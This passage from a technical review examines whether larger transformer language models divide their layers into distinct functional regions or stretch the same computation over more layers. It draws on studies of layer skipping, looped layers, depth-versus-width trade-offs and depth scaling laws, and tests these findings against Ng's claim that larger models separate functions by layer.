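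A low correlation would still be ambiguous, because it could mean either that functions are entangled or that arithmetic and emotion each have their own distinct region. It would therefore also help to measure how abruptly the model changes from one region to the next.

### Stretching the same computation

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts ask whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. They skip one layer and measure how much the update of each later layer $l$ changes:

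$$\frac{\|u_l - \bar u_l\|}{\|u_l\|}$$

Here $u_l$ is what layer $l$ adds to the residual stream in the intact model, and $\bar u_l$ is what it adds when another layer is skipped. A value near 0 means that layer $l$ hardly depends on the skipped layer. The measure uses the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because some late layers might matter only occasionally.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer has less effect once that layer lies past the middle of the stack, because the late layers hardly depend on one another. The difference between the two halves is larger when the researchers skip the layer only for the earlier part of a text and measure the effect on the tokens that follow. For most layers in the second half, that effect is almost zero.

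At about the same depth, updates also become much smaller relative to the residual stream and switch from mostly opposing its direction to mostly reinforcing it. This agreement makes a boundary near the middle more credible, although most of these measurements come from only ten GSM8K problems.

Csordás and colleagues found similar effects of skipping layers in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, which have 32 and 126 layers. If small models blur functions that large ones separate, the change at mid-depth should be more gradual in the 8B model. They report no such difference, but they don't measure how gradual the change is, and Ng might consider 8 billion parameters large enough for the functions to separate.

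To look for new computation directly, the researchers trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to each layer of Qwen2.5-14B. Each map was trained to predict the larger model's hidden state from the smaller model's on the same text. The models have 28 and 48 layers, so this took more than 1,300 maps.

Suppose a four-layer model carries out steps A, B, C and D. An eight-layer model could spread each step over two layers, giving A, A, B, B, C, C, D, D. Its sixth layer would then best match the small model's third, which is at the same relative depth. Or it could carry out A, B, C and D in its first four layers and then add four new steps. Those first four layers would match the small model's by layer number, and the small model would predict the other four poorly.

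Errors were lowest for pairs of layers at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers, in smaller steps, without adding new stages.

They tested only one pair of models, a limitation they acknowledge. A layer's best match may also be a poor one. The 14B model's hidden state has more than three times as many entries, so it could hold many features that no layer of the small model predicts. The diagonal would still appear if the predictable features came in the same order. The result is therefore evidence against the larger model adding a new stage at the end of the stack, but weaker evidence against it doing new work inside the existing stages.

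*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) gives some support for stretching. It reports that transformers of different depths, trained on the same synthetic data, had much the same profile of similarity between layers once they were deep enough for the task.

### Where the boundary falls in Qwen2.5

Hu, Zhou and Zhang applied these methods to more model sizes in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*. One measure places the boundary where layers stop opposing the residual stream and begin to reinforce it. The table shows the boundary's relative depth in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on three benchmarks, including AIME 2024, a high-school maths contest.

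| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

There is no clear trend with size. The first two models are the most useful to compare because they have the same number of layers. The larger one has over four times as many parameters, but its boundary is within one layer of the smaller one's on all three benchmarks.

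Two measures based on the logit lens put the boundary slightly later in larger models, but these measures are less stable. For a 1.5B model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length, one of them put the boundary at layer 1 on GSM8K and at layer 24 on AIME.

A boundary that stays at the same relative depth as models grow may or may not get sharper. If the change from one region to the next took four layers in every model, it would cover 14% of a 28-layer stack but 5% of an 80-layer one, and the larger model would look more cleanly divided on a plot of relative depth. If the number of layers it took grew in proportion to the model's depth, the boundary would look equally sharp in both.

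Qwen3-32B, the model in which Westerhoff and colleagues found the least fragile layer programs, is an exception to the usual pattern. Csordás and colleagues found that its early layers make little use of what other early layers computed at previous tokens. Layers start to combine that information only from about layer 40 of 64, and then nearly all the earlier layers matter. This might be a larger model separating two functions more cleanly, but size alone can't be the cause, because Llama 3.1 405B is far larger and doesn't show the same separation.

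The boundary might also depend on the question. Csordás et al. and Hu et al. both found that harder problems did not make models use deeper layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds some contrary evidence on a relational reasoning task with single-token answers. The models trained under fewer constraints used more layers to combine information and reached plausible predictions earlier on easier questions. Comparisons between model sizes should therefore use the same questions and similar training.

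Uneven use of depth also appears in protein language models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 of these models from seven families and found that a subset of layers often contributed most of the useful computation, while the rest made small refinements.

### Why deeper models can look more divided

Greater depth can make the ends of a model stand out from the middle even if no layer becomes more specialised. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured how far each layer rotates the hidden state in the Pythia models. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers rotate it by almost 90 degrees, while a typical middle layer rotates it by about 26 degrees.

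In deeper Pythia models, the two ends still turn the state by similarly large angles, but the average turn in the middle shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of layers. At that rate, a 48-layer model would have middle turns of about 13 degrees, and its ends would turn the state about seven times as far as a middle layer, compared with 3.5 times in the 24-layer model. A plot of the deeper model would show clearer regions only because each middle layer turns the state less.

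This could also explain why Ng found no helpful block in small models. If other families follow the same rule, a middle layer in an 80-layer model turns the state by about 8 degrees. Repeating one layer of a 24-layer model would turn it three times as far, and the later layers might not work properly on the result. Repetition would then fail in small models because repeating even one layer changes the state too much. Comparing a wide and a narrow model of equal depth would test this, since repeating a layer should turn the state by a similar amount in both.

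Liu and colleagues think that most middle layers work like an ensemble, in which each makes a similar contribution with its own error and the errors partly cancel. One reason is that neighbouring layers' updates point in largely unrelated directions, whereas layers following a smooth path would push in similar ones. Another comes from splitting a model's loss into parts that depend on width $m$, depth $N$ and amount of training data $D$:

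$$L = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_N}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + L_0$$

They fitted this formula to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, a series that DeepMind trained to study scaling. The fitted exponent for depth was $1.2 \pm 0.3$. They expect an exponent of 1 from an ensemble, which means that doubling the number of layers halves the depth-related part of the loss.

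If they are right, a larger model has more middle layers, but those layers are no more distinct. The evidence is indirect, however. They note that they have no calibrated reference for how unrelated a real model's updates should be, and that a smooth process can produce a similar exponent. They used small networks without attention to distinguish unrelated updates from a smooth process. Updates of similar size could also serve quite different functions.

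### Neurons that specialise with size

The best evidence that larger models separate their functions comes from individual neurons and weights, not from layers. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies "Rosetta neurons", which respond similarly in independently trained models. In larger Pythia models, these neurons fire more selectively on specialised kinds of text, while other neurons show no such shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture and amount of data, so greater exposure to specialised text can't explain the trend.

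*The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar trend for factual knowledge. It masks some feed-forward vectors and scores how much each body of knowledge depends on vectors of its own. The score rises with size across five Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and from 0.057 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.138 in Gemma-2-9B.

So Ng may be right that functions are more entangled in small models, but wrong that they separate by layer as models grow. Neurons for different functions can be in the same layer, as Han and colleagues found for three kinds of reasoning. Repeating that layer would run all of them again, so a map of which blocks help when repeated would hardly change as the neurons became more specialised.

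### Two peaks in 80-layer models

Some evidence suggests that large models have additional structure in the middle region. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, gave models short texts such as "A church and organ" and trained simple classifiers and regressions on each layer's activations. The layer whose activations best predict a property is presumably where the model represents it most clearly.

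In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, properties of a single object were clearest in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and four-part analogies in layers 10 to 15. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, relations and analogies each had two peaks, one around layers 12 to 16 and another around layers 25 to 33. The same pattern appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters.

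If the 70B model only stretched the small model's computation, it should have a single, wider peak. Its second peak fits that prediction quite well, since it lies at 0.31 to 0.41 of the depth, within the range of the small model's peak for relations (0.29 to 0.43). The first peak, at 0.15 to 0.20, has no counterpart at the same relative depth in the small model.

Bogdan also placed about 100 words of filler after some of the texts and tried to recover the relation between the original objects from the last word. In the 70B model, the relation became easier to recover during the dip and was easiest to recover around the second peak. This may be because the model first works out local meaning and then revises it using the wider context, or because two separate sequences of processing overlap.

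The comparison includes only two Llama sizes, and the larger model was instruction-tuned while the smaller one apparently was not. Both models with two peaks have 80 layers, so depth could be the cause rather than parameter count. Running the same probes on Qwen2.5 models with 28, 48 and 64 layers would show whether the second peak appears gradually. Even if it does, probes can show only that information is present, so calling the layers around the dip separate regions would also require deletion tests.

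### Trained loops help only the smallest model

Sukthanker and Cameron found that adding a loop helped larger models less, whereas it should help them more if their reasoning regions are cleaner. They added loops to Qwen3.5 base models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 100 million tokens of worked reasoning. To separate the effect of the loop from that of the fine-tuning, they also trained a twin of each model without a loop, using the same data in the same order for the same number of steps.

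The equal-parameter test compares a looped model with its unlooped twin and ignores the extra computation the loop uses. The equal-compute test compares the looped model's result with the best result an unlooped model achieves using no more computation, for example a twin allowed to write longer answers. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500.

| Model | Layer passes with loop | Twin | Looped | Best unlooped result at equal compute |
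|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 30 instead of 24 | 44.2% | 48.3% | 45.1% |
| 4B | 40 instead of 32 | 82.7% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| 9B | 40 instead of 32 | 86.5% | 85.9% | 86.4% |

Only the 0.8B model gained, and it did so in all four training runs ($p < 0.001$). The small losses at 4B and 9B were not significant. Other training recipes, including reinforcement learning and about four times as much fine-tuning data, did not produce a significant gain in the larger models either.

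Finishing more answers within the token limit explains only part of the small model's gain from looping. When a rule stopped the reasoning shortly before the limit and made the model answer, the unlooped 0.8B model rose from 44% to 54%, above the looped model without the rule. But when both models used the rule, the looped model scored 57.3% and the unlooped model 54.8% at equal compute. With three times the fine-tuning data as well, both models finished nearly all their GSM8K answers, and the looped model led by about four points.

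Sukthanker and Cameron checked whether the larger models had failed to gain because the tests were too easy. They added two years of AIME problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The 4B model solved fewer than half of the questions on each test, and the 9B model scored 6 to 13 points higher, so the 4B model had room to improve. Yet the loop changed its score on each test by at most half a point.

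They also estimated how large a gain to expect. Across all five benchmarks, the 9B model scored 7.9 points more than the 4B model and had about 2.25 times the parameters. The loop in this experiment multiplied the computation per token by 1.29. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation, the loop should have been worth about

$$\frac{\log 1.29}{\log 2.25}\times 7.9 \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

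The measured effect was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval of ±1.1. This estimate is rough, but it makes a ceiling an unlikely explanation.

This trend is the opposite of Ng's, but it doesn't refute his claim. Fine-tuning can teach a small model to use an extra pass that would harm it if its weights were frozen. All three models are also much smaller than Qwen2-72B and may all be below the size at which Ng expects regions to separate. The 0.8B model is the only one with 24 layers, so it might benefit because it has too few layers. Sukthanker and Cameron leave the reason open.

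There is less evidence on frozen small models. Sukthanker and Cameron searched for the best loop in a 113-million-parameter model they had trained. Without further training, the best loop lowered the loss only from 3.308 to 3.306, which agrees with Ng's experience. But in the experiments by Lys and colleagues, averaged loops helped Gemma-2-2B slightly more than Gemma-2-9B on five of six benchmarks, although all the gains were within the stated error.

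### What a decisive comparison would need

A direct test of Ng's claim would repeat each block of layers, without further training, in at least four sizes of one model family trained on the same data. The questions should suit each model's ability, so that every model initially scores about 50% and its score can rise or fall.

The test also has to separate the effects of depth and width. Two pairs of Pythia models have the same depth within each pair, so comparing them would do this. A full sweep takes only 300 blocks at 24 layers and 528 at 32, compared with the 2,080 that Ng tested in Qwen3.5-27B. The Pythia models are weak at mental arithmetic, so the tasks would have to be easier than his. Several training runs per size would show how much the maps vary by chance, but the public Pythia models with extra seeds have at most 410 million parameters.

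Ng's claim would gain support if, as models grew, the noise-corrected correlation between tasks rose and the boundaries sharpened, including within the pairs of models with equal depth. If the maps changed only when the number of layers changed, the finer steps of deeper models would be the better explanation. If the maps kept the same shape at every size, the larger models would be stretched versions of the smaller ones, as Csordás and colleagues believe.

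## Whether generalisable abilities need more layers

Even if a larger model only spreads a smaller model's computation over more layers, the extra layers might give it abilities that a shallow model lacks. An ability needs more layers only if a shallow model lacks it no matter how wide it is or how long it is trained. If more width or training text would let the shallow model catch up, depth helps but isn't necessary. Depth, width and training data vary together in released models, so the useful evidence comes from models that researchers train at chosen depths.

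### Trading width for depth

In the usual design, a layer of width $d$ has about $4d^2$ weights in attention and $8d^2$ in the feed-forward network. Leaving out the embeddings, a model with $N$ layers therefore has about

$$P \approx 12\,N\,d^2$$

weights. If $P$ stays fixed, halving the number of layers allows a width $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times larger. A 24-layer model of width 1,024 and a 12-layer model of width 1,448 both have about 302 million weights, but the first can carry out twice as many steps in sequence.

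*The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant of this design. It keeps the hidden state and the attention the same size at every depth, and offsets extra layers by shrinking the width $d_{\text{ff}}$ of the feed-forward networks. This rules out differences in attention capacity, but it limits how deep the models can go. Each layer has $4d^2 + 2d\,d_{\text{ff}}$ weights, which is $12d^2$ at the usual $d_{\text{ff}} = 4d$. Doubling the number of layers leaves $6d^2$ weights for each, so $d_{\text{ff}}$ falls to $d$. Tripling it leaves $4d^2$, which attention uses up, so no feed-forward network remains.

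They trained models of 41, 134 and 374 million parameters on about 131 billion tokens of web text. The best depths for predicting text were 5, 12 and 24 layers respectively. A single-layer model had 1.6 to 2 times the perplexity of the best model of the same size, but most of the gain came from the first few added layers. Past the best depth, perplexity slowly rose, starting at about the point where $d_{\text{ff}}$ became smaller than $d$. The decline in performance may therefore come from narrow feed-forward networks rather than depth itself. Narrowing the hidden state instead might have given a different best depth.

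The researchers then fine-tuned the models on tasks that test how well they handle unfamiliar inputs. In one task, COGS, the model translates English sentences into logical formulas. Some test sentences put a familiar word in a new role. "Hedgehog", for example, appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. Other test sentences have a new structure, such as relative clauses nested more deeply than any in training.

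Deeper models generally did better, but on COGS the gains levelled off at four to six layers. They levelled off at two to four layers on a version of COGS with simpler formulas and on a task that turns questions about US geography into database queries. On the remaining task, turning active sentences into passive ones, the effect of depth was too irregular to show a threshold.

Where thresholds appeared, they were about the same in all three size classes, even though the best depth for predicting text rose from 5 to 24 layers. The useful depth for these tasks is therefore closer to a fixed number of layers than to a fixed fraction of the model's depth. The two versions of COGS contain the same linguistic phenomena but have different thresholds, which suggests that some of the layers help produce the notation.

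Extra depth helped almost entirely with placing familiar words in new roles. Even the deepest of the largest models systematically failed on new structures. This counts against the idea that depth gives a model a general ability to recombine what it knows.

Deeper models also predict text better, which could account for their advantage. Petty and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning versions of the deeper models saved when their perplexity matched a shallower model's. Extra depth still improved generalisation, up to about six layers. A second check, which matched models by their loss on familiar sentences, gave the same result. Both checks used a single run per condition, but together they suggest that the first few layers help directly. They provide little evidence about the difference between, for example, 32 and 80 layers.

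### Distinct layers and repeated passes

Adding a layer adds both weights and computation, whereas looping existing layers adds only computation, so looping can help show which matters. The basic comparison in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) uses three models: $k$ layers run once, the same $k$ layers looped $L$ times, and $kL$ distinct layers. The first two have the same number of weights, and the last two do the same amount of computation.

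One task was to add up to 32 three-digit numbers without writing any intermediate sums. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Distinct layers | Times run | Layer passes | 8 numbers | 32 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 85.8 | 38.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 97.2 | 60.7 |
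| 3 | 4 | 12 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

One layer has enough weights for this task if the model can use them 12 times. The single-layer model therefore fails because it has too few steps, at least at this width. The experiment does not include a much wider single layer, so width might still make up for the missing steps.

The results are also better evidence about long computations than about unfamiliar inputs. The training sums had 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 numbers, so no model had trained on sums of 24. The two-layer model scored 71.5% on sums of 16 numbers, 49.3% on 24 and 38.8% on 32. If unfamiliarity were the problem, 24 should have been harder than 32.

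A second task used symbolic maths problems with chains of at most four dependent calculations. Guessing scores about 14%. One pass through one layer scored 24.5%, and two passes scored 52.3% with a reused layer and 54.0% with two distinct layers. Scores ranged from 66.9% to 71.3% with four passes and from 71.6% to 73.6% with eight. For a given number of passes, the number of distinct layers made little difference. The gains nearly stop at four passes, which matches the length of the longest chain. That could be a coincidence, and problems with longer chains would test it.

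Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models with up to a billion parameters on ordinary text. Looped models predicted text worse and recalled fewer facts than a 24-layer model with the same number of layer passes. On reasoning tasks they came much closer to the 24-layer model and sometimes did better, despite having far fewer weights. Each doubling of the number of passes raised accuracy by roughly the same amount.

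Repeated passes can replace distinct layers in some cases, but perhaps only if the layers are large enough. Kapl and colleagues trained a series of smaller models whose layers are the size of those in a 32-layer, 360-million-parameter model. On simple reasoning tasks, 16 distinct layers scored 21.6% when run once and 31.3% when run twice, compared with 30.0% for 32 distinct layers. But four layers scored only 14.0% when run once and 17.0% when run eight times. In their 1.7-billion-parameter series, where each layer is much larger, running four layers six times raised the score from 16.6% to 33.8%, almost level with 24 distinct layers.

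### The value of one more pass

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the exchange. All their main models make 20 layer passes per token. Two layers at the start and two at the end run once, and the 16 passes between them come from 16, 8, 4 or 2 distinct layers, which run 1, 2, 4 or 8 times. After 116 training runs, they fitted

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{\big(P_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} P_{\text{rec}}\big)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

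where $P_{\text{once}}$ and $P_{\text{rec}}$ are the numbers of weights that run once and repeatedly, $r$ is the number of repeats, $D$ is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. If $\varphi$ were 1, running a block again would be as good as adding a new block of the same size. If it were 0, running it again would add nothing.

The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block four times is therefore equivalent to having $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ distinct blocks. Two passes are equivalent to 1.4 blocks and eight to 2.6, so the average value of a pass falls as passes are added. A 410-million-parameter model that runs its middle layers four times predicts text about as well as an ordinary 580-million-parameter model, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion parameters.

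A small experiment by Sukthanker and Cameron is consistent with this. Training their 113-million-parameter model with a loop from the start lowered its loss from 3.308 to 3.289, while a 16-layer model with the same compute per token reached 3.268. The loop thus gave about half the benefit of new layers. But at this size, using the same training compute to train the original model on more text helped more than either change, lowering its loss to 3.250.

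The figure of 0.46 also depends on the model's design and training method. Adding a second residual stream that carries information between loops raised $\varphi$ to 0.65. Computing training gradients only for the last few passes, a common shortcut, lowered it to 0.38.

$\varphi$ measures average loss on ordinary text. On maths word problems and simple reasoning tasks, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models beyond the variation between runs. This could be because reasoning depends mainly on the number of passes, which is the same for all the models, or because the models were too small for these tests to show a difference. The researchers regard the question as unresolved.

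### Adding depth to a finished model

All these models learned to use their depth during training. Depth up-scaling, the method behind the language model SOLAR 10.7B, starts from a trained model, duplicates some of its layers and then continues training. Ng's method differs importantly because it leaves the weights unchanged. The extra training in depth up-scaling also makes the benefit of the added layers hard to isolate, because more training could have improved the original model too.

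Sukthanker and Cameron addressed this problem for loops by continuing to pretrain a looped Qwen3.5-0.8B alongside its twin. The looped model had the higher loss at first and overtook its twin only after about 0.5 billion tokens. In a run of 5.2 billion tokens, it never caught up with a twin that received the same training compute. A trained model evidently has to learn to use extra passes, and even then they may not be the best use of the compute. Much larger looped models such as Huginn and Ouro do gain from extra passes, but only within the range of depths they trained on.

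### What theory says about long inputs

Sukthanker and Cameron also cite a proof that a transformer becomes more expressive if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. It can then handle some tasks that no fixed number of layers can handle at every length.

Following a trail of references through a text shows why a logarithm is enough. In the task that Saunshi and colleagues call $p$-hop, the model takes the last letter of a sequence, finds the previous occurrence of that letter and moves to the letter after it. It then repeats the procedure from there. Take the sequence

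$$\text{D B A D C A}$$

The last letter is A. The earlier A comes just before the second D, so one hop leads to that D. The first D comes just before B, so two hops lead to B.

A model that makes one hop per layer needs 32 layers for 32 hops. But attention works on all positions at once, which allows a faster method. In the first step, every position finds where one hop leads. In the second, every position looks up what its destination has found and so learns where two hops lead. Further steps give 4, 8, 16 and 32 hops. In general, $p$ hops take

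$$1 + \log_2 p$$

steps, so 32 hops take six. (Each step might require more than one layer.)

In the experiment, a model with six distinct layers answered 99.6% of the 32-hop questions correctly, and one layer looped six times answered 99.5%. A three-layer model scored 73.0% and a single layer 49.0%. Guessing among the four possible letters would give 25%. These results seem consistent with doubling, but the three-layer model also scored 97.2% with 16 hops, and three doubling steps reach only four hops. The trained models must therefore do something other than plain doubling, or exploit some regularity in sequences with so few letters.

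The theorem gives a good reason to expect very shallow models to fail on such tasks. It gives much less reason to expect an 80-layer model to succeed where a 40-layer one fails, because $\log_2$ of the input length grows slowly and is only about 20 even for a million tokens. The difference between 40 and 80 layers could matter if each step took four layers, but the theorem doesn't establish how many layers a trained model uses per step. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

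### Depth as averaging

If Liu and colleagues are right that most middle layers work like an ensemble, most added layers do not carry out further steps at all. Some of the same researchers have since worked out how such an ensemble reduces error in a small attention-only model, in Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*. Suppose that each of $N$ layers makes its own prediction with error $e_l$, and that the model outputs the average. The expected squared error is then

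$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} e_l\Big)^2\Big] = C + \frac{A - C}{N}$$

where $A$ is the mean squared error of a single layer and $C$ is the mean product of the errors of two different layers. If $A = 1$ and $C = 0.2$, the error is 1 with one layer, 0.4 with four and 0.25 with 16. No number of layers brings it below 0.2, because averaging can't remove an error that all the layers share.

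Peng and colleagues gave their model a set of labelled examples and asked it to label a new input. One layer was enough when the model only had to copy the label of the matching example. When it had to average the labels of the two most similar examples, the part of the error that depth could remove fell roughly as $1/N$. It is hard for attention to put exactly half its weight on each of two examples and none on the rest. Each layer makes a slightly different error, so averaging across layers reduces the overall error.

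This is a clear case of extra layers helping with a task that doesn't need them, since no step has to wait for an earlier one. But the design almost guarantees this result, because every layer reads the same unchanged examples and the output is an average of separate predictions. The paper reports signs of the same behaviour in versions closer to a standard transformer, which makes the result more relevant to language models but doesn't show that they work this way.

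To distinguish averaging from a smooth process, Liu and colleagues trained shallower attention-free networks to imitate a 128-layer one. When all 128 layers had the same weights, so that the state changed smoothly, doubling the shallower network's depth eventually cut the depth-related loss to an eighth. When the weights were unrelated from layer to layer, doubling the depth only halved the loss, which is closer to their estimate for real language models.

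If the width-related loss also halves when width doubles, as the fit suggests, width and depth should grow together. A model with eight times as many parameters would do best with twice the width and twice the depth, since parameter count scales with the square of width times depth ($2^2 \times 2 = 8$). On this view, depth and width both make predictions more accurate, and depth has no special connection to reasoning.

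However, averaging and multi-step computation can coexist. The loss is an average over all tokens, and few tokens in ordinary text require long calculations. If extra depth lowered the loss by 1 on one token in a hundred and did nothing for the others, the average would fall by only 0.01. That would be hard to see in a scaling law, even though those tokens might include the answers to all the maths problems.

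Liu and colleagues allow that layers may form groups with different functions. They gave Pythia-12B a sentence that places the Space Needle "in downtown" and should continue with "Seattle". They corrupted the landmark's name, then restored one hidden state at a time to see which ones recovered the answer. Those states were mainly in two groups of layers. They interpret the earlier group as retrieving information about the Space Needle, and the later one as extracting the city. The later group builds on the earlier one, while the layers within each group may mostly average out one another's errors. A model would then need enough layers for every group, and further layers would only make each group more accurate.

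This picture might also explain why another pass through the same weights improves text prediction less than a new layer does. The same weights are likely to repeat some of their errors, so less of the error cancels out. This matters less when a task consists of repeating one operation, such as another addition or another hop.

### Writing the steps down

A model can also get more sequential computation by writing text before its answer. Each token it writes passes through the whole stack and then becomes part of the input for the next one. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens before its answer can therefore apply up to 3,200 layers in sequence. Each written token carries little information to the next pass, because it is one choice from the vocabulary, although the model can also consult the stored states of earlier tokens. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, in principle, a looped model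 can reproduce $T$ steps of written reasoning with $T$ loops.

Written solutions omit some of the reasoning needed to produce them, though. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) shows this with models trained from scratch on synthetic school maths problems. Suppose the task is to find $Y$, given that $X = 3 + 2$, $E = 3 + X$ and $Y = X + 2$. The training solutions calculate only $X$ and then $Y$. To write such a solution, the model has to work out that $E$ is irrelevant before it starts.

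The trained models did this well, even on problems longer than any in their training data. Probes on the last layer, applied at the end of the question, identified which quantities the model would need. On one set of problems, their accuracy was 99.8% at 15 operations, the longest length in training, and 94.7% at 23. Solutions with an unnecessary step were rare until the researchers changed the question. In more than half of these solutions, the probe had already marked the extra quantity as necessary, so the mistake was probably in the plan rather than the writing.

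The same work compared models with 4 to 20 layers, in two sizes, and found that longer reasoning requires more depth. Models need less depth if they also write out the plan, working backwards from the question. So the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take between one written token and the next, but has much less effect on how long a problem it can solve in total. Models trained to reason at length before answering should need less depth for the same problem than models that imitate textbook solutions.

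### Where more layers are necessary

Tasks with many dependent steps and no written working, such as long sums, repeated lookups and planning a solution, are the most likely to need more layers. Both theory and experiment support this. But the clearest experimental failures are in models with one to three layers, and a model with 6 to 12 layers solves the same sums and lookups almost perfectly. Nobody has shown by such experiments that a current language model lacks an ability because it has 32 layers rather than 80.

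The evidence supports the claim that extra layers help models predict text and use familiar words in new roles, but not that these abilities need them. The benefit also shrinks quickly as layers are added. Factual recall depends more on the number of distinct weights than on the number of passes. Extra depth made no meaningful difference to how the models tested by Petty and colleagues handled new sentence structures.

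Ng's arithmetic questions belong to the first group, because they allow no written working. If repeating the block helped by supplying missing reasoning steps, scores on these questions should have improved the most. But nearly all the gain on his larger question sets was in rating emotions, so that explanation is unlikely. This is not evidence against training models with more depth, because a frozen model has never learned to use a second pass.
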